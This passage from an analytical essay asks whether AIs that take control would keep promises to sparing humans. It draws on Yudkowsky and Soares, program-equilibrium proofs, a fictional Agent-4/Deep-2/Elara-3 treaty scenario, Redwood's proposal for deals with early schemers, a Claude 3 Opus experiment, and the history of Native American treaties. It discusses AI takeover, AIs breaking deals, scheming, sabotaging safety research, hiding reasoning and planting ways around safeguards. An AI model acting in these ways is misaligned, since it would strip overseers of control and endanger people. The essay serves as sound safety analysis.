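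It could also gain allies. Redwood Research suggests that an AI might spare people partly to keep human supporters until it no longer needs them. *The Polarity Problem*, an essay comparing a world with one dominant AI to a world with several, suggests that humans could have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in alliances. If people still ran enough factories and power stations to double B's chance of winning, humans' chance of surviving a war could rise to 20%. If B's weight in a merger also doubled, B would need an f of only 5c for humans to survive.

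A could recruit people too, by promising to protect them. If humans were helping B, A would no longer be indifferent to whether they lived, because killing them would help it win.

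## Whether concessions to humans would be kept once humans are powerless

In the earlier example, the AIs promised safety to the people who ran the power stations, but those people could not enforce the promise once the AIs had power stations of their own. Whether AIs would still keep such a concession depends on what else would make them do so.

If human survival is one of a merged successor's own goals, nobody has to enforce the concession. If an AI owes the concession to another AI, it will honor it for as long as the other AI cares about humans and can retaliate. If it owes the concession only to powerless humans, it needs some motive of its own to honor it.

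An agreement between AIs can become unenforceable over time. Suppose one AI, B, stays separate from another, A, and holds it to a promise to leave the Earth alone. Once A has grown to a thousand times B's size, B can no longer enforce the promise.

### No honour and no punishment

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that is indifferent to humans to break its promises to them once it becomes superintelligent. In "AIs Won't Keep Their Promises", from *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine a company with a fairly capable AI, and a reckless competitor two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the company's AI. The company could let its AI grow powerful first, in return for the AI's promise of a large share of the universe. Both sides would gain if the AI kept its word, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the company should refuse.

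Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will have a sense of honour. People sometimes keep promises to those who can no longer help or hurt them, and the usual explanation is reputation. A good reputation brings benefits only in the distant future, and evolution could not easily make people honest only when honesty would benefit them. A general distaste for cheating was simpler to evolve. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AI training to produce the same distaste. An AI could learn to keep its promises when that was useful and not care about the rest.

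They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they think a superintelligence might regard its earlier promises the way most adults regard promises they made at age four.

An AI needs a stronger sense of honour to keep a larger promise. If sparing humans takes a billionth of all resources, an AI that would give up a millionth to keep its word will spare them. Keeping a promise of half the universe would require a far stronger motive. For the smaller promise, the dispute is much like the one about kindness, and Christiano's reply about the accidents of human history also applies.

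An AI without honour would need a practical reason to keep its word. Once it has taken control, humans cannot punish it for breaking its word. They could protect themselves beforehand by refusing to empower any AI that would later betray them, but only if they could tell which AIs would.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans dealing with AIs to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. Buying makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80%. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad, dishonest salesmen make it harder for honest ones to sell. A clever salesman might sell good cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many AIs to act like this salesman, keeping deals only with parties that can tell when they are being deceived.

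The AI could offer tools for examining its own mind, but humans would have to trust the tools. It could help design safeguards, but an AI clever enough to design good ones could also leave itself a way around them. An AI that sincerely meant to keep its concessions might still not do so, because it cannot be sure what it will want after becoming much more intelligent.

The company in the example has a harder choice than the car buyer, who can walk away and keep the money. If the competitor's AI really will kill everyone, a 5% chance that the company's AI keeps its word is better than none. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that having no other option does not make a broken car work. That is true, but it is a reason to refuse only if the chance is close to zero or there is some way to stop the competitor.

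### How programs can trust each other

Two AIs might avoid this problem by reading each other's code. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2026), Caspar Oesterheld explained the idea with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players can take $1 or give the other player $3. If both give, each gets $3, and if both take, each gets $1. As in the standard game, two selfish players will both take the dollar.

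Now suppose each player submits a program to play the game, and each program can read the other. A player could submit a program that gives if the other program is identical to it and otherwise takes. If both submit this program, each gets $3, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most $1. But even an extra space in one copy would make both programs take.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which gives if it can prove that the other program will give to it, and otherwise takes. It isn't obvious what two FairBots would do, since each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. If each ran the other's program to predict its choice, neither would finish.

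The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose there were a proof of the statement "both FairBots give". Each FairBot would find the proof, which shows that the other gives, and would give too, so the statement would be true. The FairBots can therefore prove, from their code alone, that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever a suitable formal system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, both FairBots find it, and both give.

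FairBot never gives to a program that takes, as long as its proof system is sound. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, because its choice depends on how the other program behaves rather than how its code looks. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes other programs that cooperate with copies of themselves, including one that gives if it can prove that the other program will give if it does. Humans would want a similar proof before giving an AI power.

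Humans cannot work out from an AI's code what it will do as a superintelligence, so they cannot check whether it would keep its concessions to them. Oesterheld points out that humans also have no source code for the AI to read. A superintelligence might still predict them well without it.

Being predictable could even hurt humans. FairBot gives to a program that always gives, which wastes a dollar, since it could have taken without losing anything. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which gives only if it can also prove that the other program would take when facing a program that always takes. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but takes from a program that always gives. People who would empower an AI whether or not it would keep its word are like the program that always gives. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point: the superintelligence could look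 back and conclude that humans would have released any AI, trustworthy or not, so it owed them nothing.

Superficial inspection might not help. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament where many programs checked whether an opponent's code contained particular words. As he remembered it, the winning program contained those words but still took.

These results concern small programs with enough time to search for proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares use proof as a stand-in for good reasoning and don't expect real AIs to depend on it. They also think two superintelligences could take a more practical route and build a third AI together, handing over power in small steps, as A and B do. Humans could not join as equals because they could not check what the other two had built.

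### A treaty that another AI enforces

An AI that shared humans' aims could do the checking for them. This happens in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the scenario in which Agent-4 allies with a Chinese AI, now called Deep-2. By December 2027 they face Elara-3, an American AI that wants what its developers intended. The two sides could do each other enormous damage, so they negotiate.

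Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about the Earth and leave it to Elara-3. The three AIs divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the other 25% for the United States and its allies.

The misaligned AIs get three quarters even though they would probably lose a war. Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, prefers a smaller certain share to a gamble. Its concern for humans weakens its bargaining position, but the quarter it keeps is still 250 million times the billionth that human survival might take. The misaligned AIs divide their share according to power, and Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

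At first governments enforce the bargain crudely, by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a stronger AI. Inspectors from several countries watch the data centres that stay open. Meanwhile factories produce new chips that can run only Consensus-1, an AI that the other three have designed. By the end of 2028 it runs on most of the world's AI chips. It enforces a public arms-control treaty and the division of space, which the AIs have disclosed only to top American officials. It shares its name with the AI that kills almost everyone in *AI 2027*, but an AI on humans' side helped design this one.

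The AIs need an enforcer because each would do best by cooperating while that helped it and cheating once it could win alone. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could earlier rely on needing each other, but by December the balance of power is changing too quickly for that. The three AIs trust the enforcer, Consensus-1, because they designed it. Many governments accept it because they misunderstand its purpose and see few alternatives to war. The Chinese government, which has relied on Deep-2, gets nothing lasting from the deal, and a world government led by the United States replaces it in later decades.

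Americans do better because they were right to trust Elara-3. When Elara-3 and Agent-4 examined each other for signs of misalignment, human scientists found the results ambiguous, and trust in Elara-3 grew only with further testing. If Elara-3 had also been misaligned, three misaligned AIs would have designed the enforcer.

In the scenario, the AIs are not entirely confident that they have built the agreement into Consensus-1, and the scenario's author thinks it plausible that the treaty would collapse and lead to world war. Kokotajlo, who commented on the scenario, found the sequence of events a little too fast and too optimistic.

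### Paying an AI while humans are still in charge

Some researchers would reverse the order of the deal, so that the AI helps first and humans compensate it later. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes this for misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over but could help people control stronger ones. Such an AI might reveal that it has been sabotaging safety research, point out security flaws, or show how it hides its reasoning.

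An early AI might accept a deal with humans because its other options are poor. Its developers will soon replace it, and the AI that eventually takes over may have different goals. Suppose an early AI has a 1% chance of getting control of everything. Humans offer it 2% of all resources if they remain in charge, and they have an 80% chance of remaining in charge with its help. If the AI is 90% sure that humans will keep their promise, the offer is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2% = 1.44% of everything, which is better than 1%. If it is only 50% sure, the offer is worth 0.8%, and humans would have to promise more than 2.5%. They can't raise the offer indefinitely, because the AI would find an overly generous promise harder to believe.

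An AI cannot sue a company that breaks a deal with it. Redwood Research therefore suggests that the company give money to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would have a reason to behave well in the meantime, since it would be paid only if humans stayed in control.

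The proposal requires that the AI have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, directly or through a successor. The AI must want something that humans can supply without great sacrifice and don't find abhorrent. It must also remember the deal in later conversations, perhaps because its developers have trained it on documents about the agreement, and believe that people will keep their side of the deal.

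AIs have reason to doubt people's offers, because researchers often test models in invented situations and a model may mistake a real offer for another test. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton that companies attach a credible mark of honesty to real situations, including genuine offers, and compensate AIs they have deceived in safety tests.

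The article also reports an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They gave the model a way to object to tasks it didn't want to do, in some cases with a donation to causes of its choice, and tested whether this would stop it lying to them. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But the money had no more effect than an offer to pass Claude's objections to Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. The experiment shows that a current model will use such an arrangement, but not that payment persuades it to.

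It is also unclear who an agreement would bind, since a model might accept an offer in one conversation while its other copies have no information about it. An offer can also backfire. If a company paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme so that it could sell the evidence.

None of these arrangements would force an AI to keep its promises after a takeover. Transformer says a promise not to kill humans seems impossible to verify. The deals could still protect people by making a takeover less likely.

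### Law without shared values

Hanson thinks people worry too much about what future AIs will want. In *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares humans living among robots to retirees abroad. He says that a person choosing a country would not consult surveys of its residents' values and would care more about safety from theft and violence. In a follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with others unlike themselves. The two sides need languages they can translate and must know what behaviour to expect from each other, but they don't otherwise have to share values.

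This protection would not depend on a promise to humans, but the AIs would have to apply the law they use among themselves to humans too, and humans would have to own enough property to live on once their work has lost its value. There must also be several AIs, with none strong enough to ignore the law. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that powerful elites have usually cheated when they could, and that a single dominant AI would have nobody to stop it. A merger of all the AIs would create such an AI.

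Even if there are several AIs, they might leave humans out. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* replies to Hanson, and its author came to find Hanson's view more plausible, but it begins with the reason for doubt. An AI that could take someone's property would apparently do so if the property was worth more than the AI's losses from the theft and the person's future output combined. That could happen once a machine could replace the person and use the same resources much better.

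AIs might still respect human property for fear of setting a precedent. If the AIs of 2060 confiscated it because humans had become unproductive, older AIs could expect to be next. They would therefore have reason to defend a rule that protected all owners, productive or not. The argument is weaker if AIs can draw a clear line between themselves and biological humans, since taking human property would then not threaten their own.

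Humans could also lose out without anyone breaking the law. Hanson lists being outbid by the rich among the remaining reasons for fear. If an AI wanted land for a data centre, a couple who owned their house there would get a fortune, but a couple renting next door might have to leave and find that AIs had bid up the price of land, food and electricity everywhere else.

### What a predator would leave

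An AI might spare humans out of self-interest even without law. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. The AI buys the zinc if a government can credibly threaten to punish theft, and the threat is credible only if the punishment would hurt humans less than the theft. Thompson then asks what happens when the AI is too strong to punish.

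His main answer resembles the economist Mancur Olson's account of dictators. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who stays can collect more by leaving people enough to keep working. Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, s what it can take in each later year after doing so, and T what it could collect every year as a tax. Let δ be the value it places on next year's zinc as a fraction of this year's. The AI prefers to tax if

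δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the loss that seizing everything causes next year, discounted for the delay, and the right side is the immediate gain. Suppose the AI can either seize 100 tonnes today, after which people produce so little that it gets 10 tonnes a year, or tax them 40 tonnes every year. It will tax them if δ is at least 60/90, or about 67%. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily, because software doesn't grow old and most of its existence lies in the future.

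The same inequality applies if people can move to a rival AI's territory. The local AI then takes less so that they stay. Thompson also considers an AI with only one chance to rob them. People can then refuse to produce more than they need until the AI pays in advance. Suppose the AI would get 10 units of value from the zinc later, or 8 from leaving them alone and doing something else. It pays if it values later delivery at least 80% as much as immediate delivery.

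All of this depends on humans producing something the AI wants and cannot easily get without them. The table varies how much the AI could produce after seizing everything, perhaps by putting its own machines on the land, and keeps the other numbers from the taxation example.

| Tonnes per year after seizing everything | Lowest δ at which the AI prefers to tax |
|---|---|
| 10 | 67% |
| 30 | 86% |
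| 39 | 98% |
| 40 or more | It never does |

Once machines can produce as much as humans pay in tax, patience no longer protects humans. Thompson replies that humans could stay useful even if the AI was better at everything, because its processing power would have more valuable uses than making zinc. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that humans will earn enough to live on. If an extra robot needs less energy than a person and makes more zinc, the AI does better by building the robot and running it on the energy the person would have used.

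Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He argues that it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect, and that they could pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they could pay with, since the AI needs nothing they have. For example, if an AI's expanding industry was about to boil the oceans, neither taxation nor trade on credit would give it a reason to pause.

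The model also gives little indication of how well people would live. Thompson accepts that it applies to slavery, where a patient AI would provide food, education and health care as long as these raised output. That calculation does not protect people too old or ill to work. B's wish that humans live would not depend on their output, so the two motives would fail in different circumstances.

### The treaties with Native American nations

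Many historical agreements were between parties whose relative power later changed. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions the treaties between European settlers and Native Americans. The settlers broke several of these treaties once the tribes could no longer resist, but largely kept some others. The United States and Native American nations made about 600 agreements between 1784 and 1911, enough for a statistical study.

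Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, used a computer to compare the wording of agreements between the United States and American Indian nations. He found that the agreements could be placed on a single scale, from mild to harsh, based on the land and resources the nations had to give up. He then examined when the average terms changed, and found that the 1871 reform historians had pointed to had little effect. That reform ended the president's power to negotiate treaties with the nations and gave the House of Representatives more influence.

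The turning point came about 50 years earlier, in the 1820s, when an increasingly powerful United States began to drive harder bargains with weakening American Indian nations, according to *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014), a summary of the research. Spirling concludes that institutions make little difference to the weaker side when the other has overwhelming economic and military power.

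This evidence about the terms of new agreements fits the assumption that bargaining weight follows power, but it doesn't measure how often the United States kept its existing promises. The history of particular treaties is more useful for that. In 1851 and 1852, American negotiators signed 18 treaties with more than 100 nations in California. The nations gave up about 66 million acres and were to keep about 8 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost the 8 million acres too.

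In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The federal government did not defend the Cherokee, and in 1838 the army forced them west on a march that killed thousands. Georgia's settlers relied on property rights too, but they saw the Cherokee as a separate group, so taking Cherokee land did not threaten their own farms. Hanson's argument would fail among AIs for the same reason if they regarded humans as a separate class of owner.

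Settlers became more powerful in the 19th century, but they also wanted more land as their numbers grew, and Spirling's scale cannot fully separate the effects of the two. A comparison between states suggests that demand for land mattered. Georgia had good farmland and, from the late 1820s, a gold rush. Settlers wanted northern Michigan less, and only 651 of the roughly 8,000 Native people in Michigan moved west, although officials pressed them to leave. If demand explains the difference, an AI that had little use for the Earth might leave humans alone even without a strong reason to keep its word.

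Some of the old promises were enforced again much later. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that land promised to the Creek Nation in the 1830s was still a reservation for federal criminal law, because Congress had never said otherwise. The Creek could benefit because they had survived and the courts still treated the treaties as law. If an AI broke its promise by letting everyone die, no one would be left to seek its enforcement later.
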